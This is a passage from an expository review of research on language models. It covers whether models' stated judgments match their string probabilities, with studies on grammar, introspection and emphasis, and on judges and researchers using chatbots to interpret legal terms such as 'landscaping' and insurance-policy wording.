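3. They measured how alike any two models were, both by category (near-copy, tuned version of the same model, same family, unrelated) and by how closely their direct scores matched.
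4. They used a regression to check whether a model's answers matched its own direct scores better than this similarity would predict.

They found no such advantage. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities somewhat better when the two models were more alike, but they matched its own probabilities no better than those of similar models. Among the OLMo models, answers correlated on average at 0.145 with the probabilities of the other OLMo models and at 0.134 with the model's own. On the full set of pairs, the figures were 0.362 and 0.363.

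The answers contain information about grammar, since random answers would not correlate with any model's probabilities. But an OLMo model's answers predict the probabilities of closely related models about as well as they predict its own. If the same holds for rules, a model's answer that the heatwave question isn't medical advice may reflect an interpretation shared by similar models rather than what that model would do.

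Judging grammar might require a more sophisticated form of self-knowledge than predicting a word, so Song and colleagues ran a second experiment on word prediction. They built four sets of 1,000 items, each item consisting of an opening and two candidates for the last word. One set came from Wikipedia and one from news published in late October 2024, after most of the models' training data ended. In one news item, the opening is "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" and the candidates are "base" and "untrained". Nearly every model got such items right by both methods. This makes introspection hard to detect, because answers and probabilities that are both correct will match even between different models.

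The other two sets had no correct answers. In one, Song and colleagues replaced every word of the news sentences with another of the same part of speech, and in the other they strung words together at random. These sets gave the models their best chance to report their own arbitrary leanings, but when asked, the models chose more or less at random. Across the four sets, the OLMo models' answers correlated with their own probabilities only 0.003 to 0.008 more than with those of other OLMo models, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

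Song and colleagues failed to find introspection, but this doesn't show that models lack it. The near-copies had only 7 or 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so the strictest comparison left out the large models whose answers were most accurate. For models of 70 billion parameters or more, the closest comparison was between a plain text predictor and its instruction-tuned version. Using more similar models also makes the comparison stricter but leaves less room for either model to show an advantage in predicting itself. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might give a positive result. Models trained to predict their own behaviour have done so better than other models trained on the same facts.

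Other papers distinguish self-knowledge from introspection differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the combined results as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because they share their own learned abstractions, but not that they are aware of their own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even access to internal states that outsiders lack would not be enough for introspection, since everything a model computes uses its internal states. This includes tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as labelling a film review as positive.

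A developer doesn't need to settle that dispute, but could in practice mistake an inference for a self-report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare such an inference to a patient learning that he has a fever by reading a thermometer. They asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. This isn't very surprising, since the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, and a model can only infer it from the words already sampled. Still, a model asked whether it would refuse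 a request could similarly infer its answer from how the request sounds.

### Stress that only the context can settle

The grammar tests compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) uses pairs of grammatical sentences where the context decides which one fits. This is closer to interpreting a rule, where the same reply about drinking water may or may not be medical advice depending on who asked.

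His subject was focus, the way stress on a word can change what a sentence conveys. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and her friend one book each, and nothing else. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, because a book is all the teacher got. "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false, because the friend got one too. Stress also matters in answers to questions. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd reply.

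Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, underlining, and several codes for bold and italics. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. To measure string probability, he gave each model the context and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences as replies. He also tried two wordings of a forced choice between the sentences and two of a yes/no question about each sentence alone. Like Song and colleagues, he ran the forced choice in both orders and combined the results.

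String probabilities did better than chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller models they clearly beat both kinds of question. In the larger models the forced choice matched them and sometimes beat them, by a wide margin in Gemma 4. Forced choices gave the three best results in the experiment. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, scored 95.3% with one wording and 91.7% with the other, and Qwen3.5 27B scored 91.3%. When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models scored only slightly above chance, so most of their success depended on the context. They presumably stayed above chance because some words attract stress in any context.

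The wording of the question also mattered. In Gemma 4 12B and 26B, only one of the two forced-choice wordings significantly outperformed string probability. Someone who tried only the other wording would have found no significant advantage to asking.

### Why unusual text hurts string probabilities

Pasternak attributes this to the fact that models rarely add emphasis unless the conversation calls for it. A sentence with a sudden bold word is therefore improbable as a reply, whether or not the right word is bold. Both sentences in a pair contain such a word, so the penalty would cancel if emphasis were equally improbable on every word. But a model may give emphasis a higher probability on one noun than on another, and that difference can outweigh the effect of the context.

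Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out the mathematics of a similar problem. They treat a sentence as the product of a message $m$ that someone wants to express and of whether the person puts it into words correctly ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ is then a sum over the ways it could have come about:

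$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

If errors are rare, the probability of a correct sentence is roughly that of its message, $P(m)$. The probability of the same sentence with one error is roughly $c\,P(m)$, where $c$ is small and reflects how rare the error is. Both sentences in a minimal pair have the same message, so $P(m)$ cancels in the ratio of their probabilities and the comparison isolates the error. If the messages differ, the ratio also depends on how common each message is. Suppose $c$ is 1/100 and one message is 300 times as common as another. A faulty sentence with the common message is then three times as probable as a correct sentence with the rare one. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people write about one moon far more often than several.

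This also explains why no cut-off on probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from several grammar datasets and tried five ways of turning probabilities into a score. With the best one, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. The same models were correct on about 80% of the matched pairs.

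Out-of-place emphasis, like a rare message, plausibly changes the probability for reasons other than the one under test. According to Pasternak, the forced choice guards against this in two ways. The strange marking is part of the prompt, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write it. The model also sees both sentences at once, which makes it clearer what it has to compare.

He tested the explanation by using even stranger marking, which no model would be likely to write. He replaced the capitals and bold with ten random strings of symbols, each placed before the stressed word and repeated backwards after it, so that a stressed "book" might look like "@%;book;%@". If the explanation is right, this change should worsen the results from string probabilities more than those from forced choices.

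Accuracy fell overall, but string probabilities still beat chance in every model. The models had evidently learned something about focus that doesn't depend on the usual ways of marking it. As predicted, string probabilities lost more accuracy than forced choices did, even after Pasternak adjusted for their higher starting accuracy in the smaller models. Across 17 models and two wordings, the forced choice was significantly better in five of 34 comparisons with ordinary marking and in twelve of 34 with random symbols.

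Performance on the yes/no question fell to roughly chance, although that question also puts the strange marking in the prompt. Moving the marking from the reply to the prompt therefore can't be the whole explanation, and seeing the two sentences together probably matters more. The sentences differ only in where the symbols are, which strongly suggests to a model that sees both that the position means something. Pasternak warns that his yes/no prompts may have been poor, and that focus is only one test case.

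### How the form of the question changes the result

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, found the opposite ranking of the two kinds of question. They compared nine methods on eight models, using 67,000 English minimal pairs and 16,000 Chinese ones. Three methods measured the probability of the bare sentence, with or without a correction for length. Four measured its probability after a lead-in such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." The other two used questions. One asked the model to choose between sentences A and B. The other asked about each sentence separately and counted the model as correct if "Yes" was more probable for the grammatical one.

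The table gives the percentage of pairs that two of the models got right under four of the methods.

| Method | Llama 3 70B Instruct, English | Qwen2 57B, English | Llama 3 70B Instruct, Chinese | Qwen2 57B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bare sentence | 77.1 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 85.4 |
| Probability with a lead-in | 83.5 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 87.9 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 88.9 | 89.0 | 76.9 | 87.2 |
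| Choice of A or B | 81.9 | 80.8 | 69.2 | 77.3 |

In English, the probability of "Yes" was the best method for five of the six models, and two of them slightly exceeded the human score of 88.6%. In Chinese, the lead-in method was best for all six models, and the probability of "Yes" did worse than the bare sentence for five of them. Asking did better in Hu and Levy's small Mandarin follow-up, however, so the advantage of asking evidently depends on the model and the prompt as well as the language.

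The A/B question probably did poorly largely because models prefer one letter. Ide and colleagues put the sentences in random order but asked each question only once, and took the model's choice as its answer. Although A was right half the time, Mixtral chose it in 70% of the English pairs. Song and colleagues, like Pasternak, asked in both orders and combined the probabilities, which removes most of this bias. An evaluator who asks a model to choose between two readings of a rule should do the same.

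The "Yes" method cancels a different bias, the tendency to answer yes, which spoiled Dentella and colleagues' results. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for the good sentence and 0.90 for the bad one, Ide and colleagues count it as correct, even though it would say yes to both. But the bias returns when a developer asks for a verdict on a single request.

Instruction tuning may help a model answer without improving its string probabilities. For Llama 3, tuning raised the accuracy of the "Yes" method in English from 73.6% to 88.9%, while the accuracy of the bare sentence probability fell from 79.6% to 77.1%. Tuning did not help Qwen2, which scored 89.0% when asked before tuning and slightly less after.

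### One true measure, or two abilities

One interpretation of the low agreement that Song and colleagues found is that string probabilities reflect a model's real linguistic knowledge and its answers reflect something else. A model might have learned facts about English from textbooks and websites, and could then answer correctly without drawing on whatever it uses to write sentences. Song and colleagues lean towards this interpretation when they warn against treating prompted answers as direct evidence of a model's knowledge of language. If they are right, the higher accuracy of large models' answers is irrelevant, because the answers measure something different.

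Pasternak proposes a more equal relationship between string probabilities and questions. A language model has to interpret input and generate output, and it may use partly different knowledge for each. In what he calls a loose comparison, measuring string probabilities is like testing production, and asking questions is like testing comprehension.

People's ability to understand language can differ from their ability to produce it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites research on more than 100,000 children, which found that they typically understand forms of language before they can produce them. Adults also show different biases when speaking and when interpreting. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) explains that someone interpreting an ambiguous "he" considers both whom the speaker was likely to mention next and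 why the speaker used a pronoun. A child's understanding still counts as knowledge of English, even when she can't yet produce what she understands.

The analogy is weaker for models, because the same network reads and writes. Even when researchers measure the probability of a string, the network processes the sentence as input while predicting it as output. Pasternak's experiments are consistent with separate abilities, but also with a single ability that one method measures badly when the text is odd.

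The failure to find introspection also does not settle whether answers draw on textbook facts or on a separate ability to comprehend. In either case, they should have no special link to the model's own probabilities.

Ide and colleagues combined the methods by taking a majority vote among five sets of judgments. For Qwen2 in English, five sets based on the probability of "Yes" gave 89.5%, five based on the lead-in method gave 84.3%, and a mixture of three and two gave 90.2%. The "Yes" method did better on subject-verb agreement, and the lead-in method on quantifiers such as "fewer than six". Two partly separate abilities would produce this pattern, but so would two imperfect measurements of a single ability, because voting helps whenever two methods make different mistakes. In either case, the gains are a reason to keep both measures.

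### A rule in words the model would not write

The two readings lead to different advice when a rule uses strange wording. Suppose the developer drops "medical advice", writes "do not provide Band C health content" instead, and defines Band C in the next paragraph. A model would almost never write "This is Band C health content" on its own.

If string probabilities are the true measure, the developer would have reason to worry about a model that explains Band C perfectly but whose probabilities hardly respond to the term. Its explanation might just repeat the definition, with no connection to how it writes replies. The remedy would be to reword the rule in terms the model itself uses.

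If answers test comprehension, a low or erratic probability for sentences about Band C matters much less, because the model has to read the term but not write it, and a question checks whether it can read it. Pasternak's results with random symbols give this limited support. The large models could often tell which word an unfamiliar marker ought to stress, even though string probabilities had become a poorer guide.

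His results also suggest asking the model to compare requests. The developer could show it two, such as the heatwave question and one about a child's dose of ibuprofen, and ask which is more clearly Band C, then ask again with the order reversed. Asking about each request alone would be riskier, since the yes/no questions did worst on the strangest text. Comparisons only rank the requests, so to find a boundary the developer would have to compare the heatwave question with several requests that the definition places just inside or just outside Band C. None of these experiments tried this with a rule.

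Ranking every request correctly shows only that a model can read the rule. When the user asks about water, the model has to write a reply in ordinary words that don't mention Band C. The model may use different knowledge to write that reply than to read the rule, if the production and comprehension interpretation is right.

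## Disputed words in legal texts

A court deciding whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping" faces much the same problem as a developer deciding whether the heatwave question is a request for "medical advice". The court's problem is easier to study because researchers can compare a model's answer with the court's decision or a survey of ordinary speakers. These standards are less clear-cut than those in the grammar experiments, and they can conflict with each other.

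### A judge consults chatbots

Many American judges read laws and contracts by their ordinary meaning, roughly what an ordinary speaker would take the words to mean, and often consult dictionaries to find it. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, also tried chatbots. He described the results in two concurring opinions, which judges write when they agree with a decision but want to add something.

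In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a homeowner sued a landscaper over a ground-level trampoline, and the landscaper's insurer refused to pay because the policy covered only "landscaping". As Scher recounts in *Beyond Words* (2025), one dictionary limited landscaping to natural features and another to work with an aesthetic purpose. Judge Newsom thought both definitions were too narrow, since the first excluded walkways and accent lights and the second excluded regrading a yard. "As a lark", he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", which matched his intuitions.

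That agreement is weak evidence, since Newsom already knew which examples he wanted the definition to cover. The definition also doesn't settle the dispute, because someone still has to decide whether a trampoline alters the features of the land in the relevant sense. The court didn't need to decide this, because the landscaper had said in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment.

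The second case, *United States v. Deleon*, concerned a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier. The sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" the victim. This time Newsom put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) describes this as a "mini experiment" to see how the responses changed. The wording varied slightly, but the definitions consistently required bodily contact or a device such as a rope. The court held that the robber had restrained the cashier by holding him at gunpoint. Newsom, who recommends chatbots as a supplement to the usual tools, agreed with the decision even though their definitions suggested the opposite result.

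Newsom argues for using language models because they train on an enormous range of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip columns, and so can predict how ordinary people use words. This supports studying a model's predictions of ordinary text, but Newsom asked a metalinguistic question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Prompting from the bench*. They think a model's answer to such a question probably draws more on what people have written *about* words, for example in dictionaries and language forums, than on how people use them.

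Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, also advise judges against asking chatbots directly what a legal term means. For each of Newsom's two terms, they looked for small changes to the question that would reverse the answer, and found some. Because they chose the changes for that purpose, their result shows that a judge or a lawyer could obtain the opposite answer, but not how often this would happen by accident.

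### What ten identical questions can show

The law professor Jonathan Choi criticises Newsom's experiment for a different reason in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). In Scher's summary, Choi objects that the variation between sampled replies depends on the temperature setting. A judge may therefore get ten similar replies because the temperature is low rather than because the model is confident.

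Suppose a reply's conclusion depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the token that leads to "requires physical force". This probability rises to 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at temperature 2. The chance that all ten replies say force is required is then about 55% at temperature 0.5, 11% at temperature 1 and less than 2% at temperature 2. The model's scores for the tokens are identical in all three cases. A judge using an ordinary chat window doesn't usually know which temperature applies.

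Scher goes further and calls the variation an artefact that reveals no genuine uncertainty. That is too strong, because at temperature 1 the share of replies that give an answer estimates its probability, although ten replies estimate it poorly. Even if a quarter of all replies would have defined restraint without physical force, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time.

A more serious limit is that Newsom worded his question the same way each time, so he could not learn whether different wording would have changed the answer. Collecting a thousand replies to the same wording at a known temperature would not have removed this limit.

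### Choi's confidence score

Choi's alternative avoids sampling altogether. He asks the model how confident it is in an interpretation, on a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". He then reads the probabilities of the numbers that it might write and averages the numbers, weighting each by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_v v\,P(v)}{\sum_v P(v)}$$

Here $v$ is a number on the scale and $P(v)$ is the probability that the model writes it. Suppose a developer asks the heatwave question this way, and these are the five most likely answers (again invented).

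| Number the model might write | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Total | 0.95 | 24.5 |

The score is 24.5 divided by 0.95, or about 26. The model would write 20 every time under greedy decoding, and a single sampled answer could be anything from 10 to 80. The score uses all five numbers and is the same each time it is calculated, apart from small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model.

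The score combines the confidence that the model states, here 20, with the probability that it will state that number, here 0.45. A model could be almost certain to write "50", or equally likely to write "0" and "100", and the score would be 50 either way. In the first case the model's answer expresses doubt, while in the second it would always express certainty but could favour either side. These cases have different distributions, but averaging removes the difference.

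Choi's method can remove the effects of sampling, but the model still has to respond to a question about the term, so the effects of asking remain.

### Two thousand wordings

Choi also tested those effects, using five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue for using language models to interpret contracts. In one example, they gave models a whole loan agreement and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 that it allowed the borrower to repay early. The models answered with high confidence that it didn't, but the court had found the agreement ambiguous on that point.

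According to Purushothama and colleagues, Arbel and Hoffman used 20 machine-generated paraphrases of each question. Choi had Claude 3.5 generate 2,000. Scher reports that GPT-4o was completely confident in one answer for some of the paraphrases and just as confident in the opposite answer for others.

Choi also gave eight models the same questions about ordinary meaning and measured how far they agreed with each other. Agreement was 0.051 among the models and 0.285 among 1,007 people who answered the same questions, where zero would mean no agreement beyond chance. Scher labels both numbers *p*, probably a misprint for the Greek letter rho, the usual symbol for a correlation. The human figure is modest too, so the questions must have divided people. But the models' answers were close to unrelated to one another, so at most a few of the models could have matched what ordinary speakers think.

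The two kinds of variation add up in a simple way. If $q$ is the wording of the question and $v$ the number that the model writes, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{Var}(v \mid q)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid q]\big)$$

The first term is the average spread of answers to a single wording, which is all that Newsom's repetitions could measure. The second is the spread between the average answers to different wordings. Choi's score gives $\mathbb{E}[v \mid q]$ directly, so it eliminates the first term but leaves the second unchanged. The second term was large in his experiment.

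Some of the variation in Choi's results may come from paraphrases that changed the question enough to deserve a different answer. Purushothama and colleagues note that his machine-written versions sometimes changed the wording substantially, and similar-sounding questions about a contract can differ in meaning. How much of the variation comes from such changes is unknown, so his results are better evidence that the models' answers are unstable than of how unstable they are.

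### Eight cases from the Ninth Circuit

Scher applied the confidence score to decided cases. He took eight decisions from 2023 to 2025 by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In each, the outcome depended on how a text was read, and the court expressly said whether the text was ambiguous. For each decision, he had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 100 versions of the question, asked GPT-4 Turbo each one, and recorded the five most likely numbers with their probabilities. The table shows the average score over the 100 versions, where a score of 100 means "yes".

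| Case | Question | Average score | Court's majority | Scher's classification of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buero* | Is waiting for a security check "time of authorized attendance"? | 66 | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| *Gonzales* | Does "function or duty" cover only duties that an official can't delegate? | almost 100 | Clear: yes | Clear: yes |
| *Leuthauser* | Are airport screeners "investigative or law enforcement officers"? | 32 | Clear: yes | Ambiguous |
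| *M&T Farms* | Is selling the partners' crops a "farming activity"? | 98 | Ambiguous | Clear: yes |
| *Toledo* | Does "charged with" include informal charges? | 43 | Clear: yes | Ambiguous |
| *Paulson* | Does "on the date of the decedent's death" also limit "receives"? | mostly "yes" | Clear: no | Clear: yes |
| *Scheu* | Did a man who dragged his victim into a cornfield "abduct" her? | 99 | Clear: yes | Clear: yes |
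| *Trumbull* | Can a pistol loaded with 17 rounds accept a "large capacity magazine"? | 100 | Ambiguous | Clear: yes |

In Scher's study, the model matched the court in four of the eight cases: *Buero*, *Gonzales*, *Paulson* and *Scheu*. His abstract, table and discussion give this total, and the table's rows add up to it, but one passage of his results gives five. Even four overstates the agreement, because in *Paulson* the court and the model both found the text clear but read it in opposite ways. The court found a clear meaning in five of the eight texts, and the model confidently agreed with that meaning in two of them.

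In *Buero*, the model's scores matched the court's view only on average. Amazon workers in Oregon wanted pay for time spent in security queues, and the court thought the statute allowed two readings. The model's scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, and few were near the average of 66, which looks like mild support for the workers. An average of 66 could come from 50 versions scoring 100, 32 scoring 50 and 18 scoring 0, with a standard deviation of 38 points, or from all 100 versions scoring 66, with a standard deviation of zero. *Leuthauser* and *Toledo* showed similar clusters.

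Scher concludes that the model "agreed" with the court in *Buero* because different wordings pushed it to opposite answers, not because it recognised an ambiguity. This seems right, because the same model's answers formed clusters when only the wording changed. His comparison with people is weaker. He says their answers would typically form a bell curve, but he gives no survey data, and people faced with a phrase that has two readings might well split into two groups.

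His comparison with the courts has other problems. A confidence score measures how sure the model is about one application of a term, not whether the term is ambiguous. In *Trumbull* the majority found "large capacity magazine" ambiguous because "large" is a matter of degree, while the model gave a score of 100 for a pistol loaded with 17 rounds. Both could be right, just as someone can be certain that a question about a toddler's ibuprofen dose seeks medical advice without knowing exactly what else counts as medical advice. In *M&T Farms* the court also found a term, "farming activity", ambiguous, but it then accepted the government's interpretation, under which selling the crops counted, so the model's confident "yes" matched the court's result.

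The judges also had more information than the model. In *Toledo* they read the rest of the extradition treaty and compared it with similar treaties, whereas the prompt that Scher reproduces contains only the phrase "charged with" and the fact that it comes from an extradition treaty. Scher's explanations of the model's errors are guesses. He thinks that in *Leuthauser* the model misread a list of three powers joined by "or" as if an officer needed all three, which is possible, but the model's answer, a number between 0 and 100, can't confirm it.

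The 50% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only eight cases and one model, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The scattered scores are more informative because they don't depend on whether the court was right.

### One claim, nine ways of asking

Purushothama and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled experiment, using 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car's accessories, and a minor accident damages the satnav that was in the car. The prompt asks whether Steve is covered, "considering just how 'accessory' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English". The standard for the answers was an earlier survey in which more than 1,300 ordinary Americans judged the stories, about 30 per story.

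The researchers asked about each story in nine fixed forms rather than having a model paraphrase the question. These included "is he covered—yes or no?", "no or yes?", "is he *not* covered?", "do you disagree that he is covered?" and a choice between options A and B in either order. They tested 14 open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4. To get a verdict, they added the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as the first token and compared the total with the corresponding total for "no".

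When asked the plain yes/no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 stories, and three of them did so on all 138. The verdict stayed the same across the nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and story.

The figure may not reflect unstable interpretation alone, because a bias towards "yes" can also produce inconsistent answers. A model that ignored the story and answered "yes" and "A" to everything would find the claimant covered under five of the nine forms and not covered under the other four, which reverse the meaning of the answer. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 stories. It doesn't seem to be interpreting "accessory" at all, so its inconsistency probably isn't evidence of an unstable interpretation. The same bias spoiled Dentella and colleagues' grammar test, and it produces inconsistency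 here because some of the questions contain a "not".

GPT-4 did much better, giving the same verdict under at least seven of the nine forms for 125 stories and under at least eight for 68. Unanimity is a strict standard, and "do you disagree with the statement that John is not covered?" is hard for people as well. But even without the four most troublesome forms, only a third of the combinations were unanimous, and simple changes in wording had large effects. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models had to agree or disagree with a statement, and changing "covered" to "not covered" in that statement shifted the share of claims they would cover by about 45 percentage points. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a party to a lawsuit could exploit this by trying prompts until one gives the desired answer.

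More encouragingly, the newer *Sense and Sensitivity* (Petersen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording on similar material when it reasoned before answering. Its answers still didn't match people's well.

### Agreement with ordinary speakers

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2025) distinguishes two failings. A model may give inconsistent answers, or it may give consistent answers that don't measure what ordinary people understand. GPT-5's results suggest that a developer can fix much of the first failing without fixing the second.

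To test the second, Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who thought a claimant was covered with the difference between the model's two probabilities, P(covered) minus P(not covered). The best result came from GPT-4 with the plain yes/no question, where a linear fit accounted for 60% of the variation in people's judgments ($R^2 = 0.60$). The best Llama model reached 0.52, and no model with fewer than 70 billion parameters exceeded 0.5. The same Llama model did far worse with other forms of the question, and with one of them the probability difference tended to rise as the share of people who thought the claimant was covered fell.

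With the best possible cutoff between "covered" and "not covered" on its scale, GPT-4 would have matched the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always saying "covered". But they used the human answers to set that cutoff, which a judge could not do. GPT-4's errors are also not obvious. In one story, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers water that escapes from an "internal source". GPT-4 favoured coverage by 0.85, but only 17% of people agreed.

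Eric Martínez draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar numbers in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025). Using questions from real cases, he found that GPT-4 gave the same answer as the majority of laypeople on 78% of the items, and on 83% of the items where that majority was clear. He also surveyed judges and lawyers, whose answers often differed from laypeople's, and concluded that under controlled conditions a model can predict the public's view at least as reliably as a court does. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when.

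Both have a point, and they mostly disagree about what to compare the model with. 78% may be an improvement on a judge's intuition and a dictionary the judge chose. Arbel and Hoffman similarly argue that a model need only be harder to misuse than the existing tools. But Martínez used yes/no questions to measure agreement, and that form also gave the best results for the strongest models in the other experiment. A model that does well with one form of question is still open to misuse if the people using it can choose the form.

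The probabilities did contain information that written answers would have hidden. When asked whether it agreed that a claimant was "not covered", the large instruction-tuned Llama model answered that nearly every claimant was not covered, so its answers are almost useless as verdicts. Yet its probabilities still rose and fell somewhat with people's judgments, with an $R^2$ of 0.26. Despite a heavy bias towards one answer, the model could to some extent tell stronger claims from weaker ones, just as some models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones despite a similar bias.

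A probability of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is 90% sure, and Purushothama and colleagues don't treat it that way. On the same yes/no questions, one 8-billion-parameter model always gave "covered" a probability between 0.21 and 0.59, whereas GPT-4's probabilities ranged from 0 to 1. A score of 0.55 is therefore near the top of the smaller range but near the middle of GPT-4's.

### When the first token is not the answer

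Reading a verdict from the first token assumes that the model begins its reply with the verdict, which chat models often don't do. If asked whether the heatwave question is a request for medical advice, a model might give a probability of 0.90 to "This", 0.04 to "Yes" and 0.02 to "No". A researcher who compares only the last two would conclude that the model favours "Yes" by two to one. But the reply that begins with "This" might continue "is general health information, so the rule doesn't apply".

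In *"My Answer is C"* (2024), Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that first-token probabilities often misrepresent the answers instruction-tuned models go on to write. In *Look at the Text* (2024), they found that the written answers were more robust than those probabilities to changes in the question. Some of the instability researchers find in first-token probabilities may therefore come from using them to read the model's answer, and may not be present in the text a user would see.

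Purushothama and colleagues knew of the problem, so they ended their prompts with a cue such as "Final answer is:", which leaves the model little to write except the verdict. They compared first-token verdicts with verdicts they extracted from the text by hand, and found the first token more robust. Among 1,242 replies by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, only 14 may have stated a judgment in words instead of choosing an option, as the question required. The two groups' results are compatible, because a cue changes whether the first token carries the answer. But a judge who types an ordinary question into a chatbot supplies no such cue, so the cue makes the measurement cleaner but less like real use.

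The total probability of the permitted answers helps show whether comparing "Yes" with "No" is informative. For the model that begins its answer with "This", the total is only 0.06, compared with 0.92 in the original heatwave example, so the comparison is uninformative.

When the permitted answers do hold most of the probability, there is good evidence that the whole distribution is a better measure than the most probable answer alone. The evidence comes from judge models, which developers use to score other models' replies. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that these judges' ratings have low agreement over repeated runs of the same prompt. Turning sampling off makes a judge give the same rating every time, but it lowered agreement with human raters. The repeated ratings evidently contained information that a single fixed rating lost.

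Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) that the mean of a judge model's score distribution did better than its single most likely score. For example, a judge might score two replies from 1 to 5, giving the first a probability of 0.05 for a 3, 0.60 for a 4 and 0.35 for a 5, and the second 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05 for the same scores. The most likely score is 4 for both, so a user who turns sampling off sees a tie, but the means are 4.3 and 3.7.

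This supports Choi's use of an average within a single wording, but not averaging over wordings that produce opposite answers. In *Buero*, for example, almost none of the scores are close to the mean.

### From a contract to a system prompt

A developer could apply the same procedure to "do not give medical advice" by writing a hundred versions of the question, computing a confidence score for each and examining the spread. If the heatwave question scores between 20 and 30 in every version, the model's answer is stable, and the developer has established this more exactly and with fewer queries than by sampling thousands of replies. Reasoning models still require repeated sampling because their makers generally withhold the probabilities. Purushothama and colleagues cite Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked closed commercial models with a reasoning step which party should win a case and got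 different answers to the same prompt.

If half the versions score near 0 and half near 100, however, no calculation will extract the model's real interpretation from them. The average depends on which versions the developer happened to include. A larger share of questions containing "not" would change it, at least in a model with a strong bias towards "yes". The developer can't solve this by giving the most weight to the wording used in practice, because in practice the model gets only the rule and the user's message, and nobody asks it whether a request counts as medical advice.

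These legal studies end when the model has answered the question, so they don't show how it would apply the term. This matters less for a judge than for a developer. Newsom wanted an answer about "physically restrained", and he would then apply the term himself or decline to, whereas the developer's model has to apply it. In the insurance stories, GPT-4 favoured coverage by a wide margin when asked, but the experiments don't show whether it would pay the claim. To test this, a researcher could put the policy into a system prompt, give the model the job of paying or rejecting claims, and send it the sculptor's bill for her walls.

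## Words and concepts tested in use

Two studies go further than the legal experiments by examining what a model does with a word. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) examines style words such as "witty", which have no official definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) covers textbook concepts such as the haiku, for which a definition is plainly right or wrong.

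### A word as the change it causes

People add "witty" to a prompt because they want the reply to change in a particular way. Jones and colleagues treat the change that actually happens as the word's meaning for the model, and call it the word's operational semantics. They don't need to ask the model about wit to measure this. Their method, TED (short for "thesaurus error detector"), turns the change into a list of numbers. For "witty" the steps are:

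1. The model answers an ethical question, for example why it is okay for a company to test its products on animals.
2. It gets its answer back with an instruction to make it wittier, and writes a witty version.
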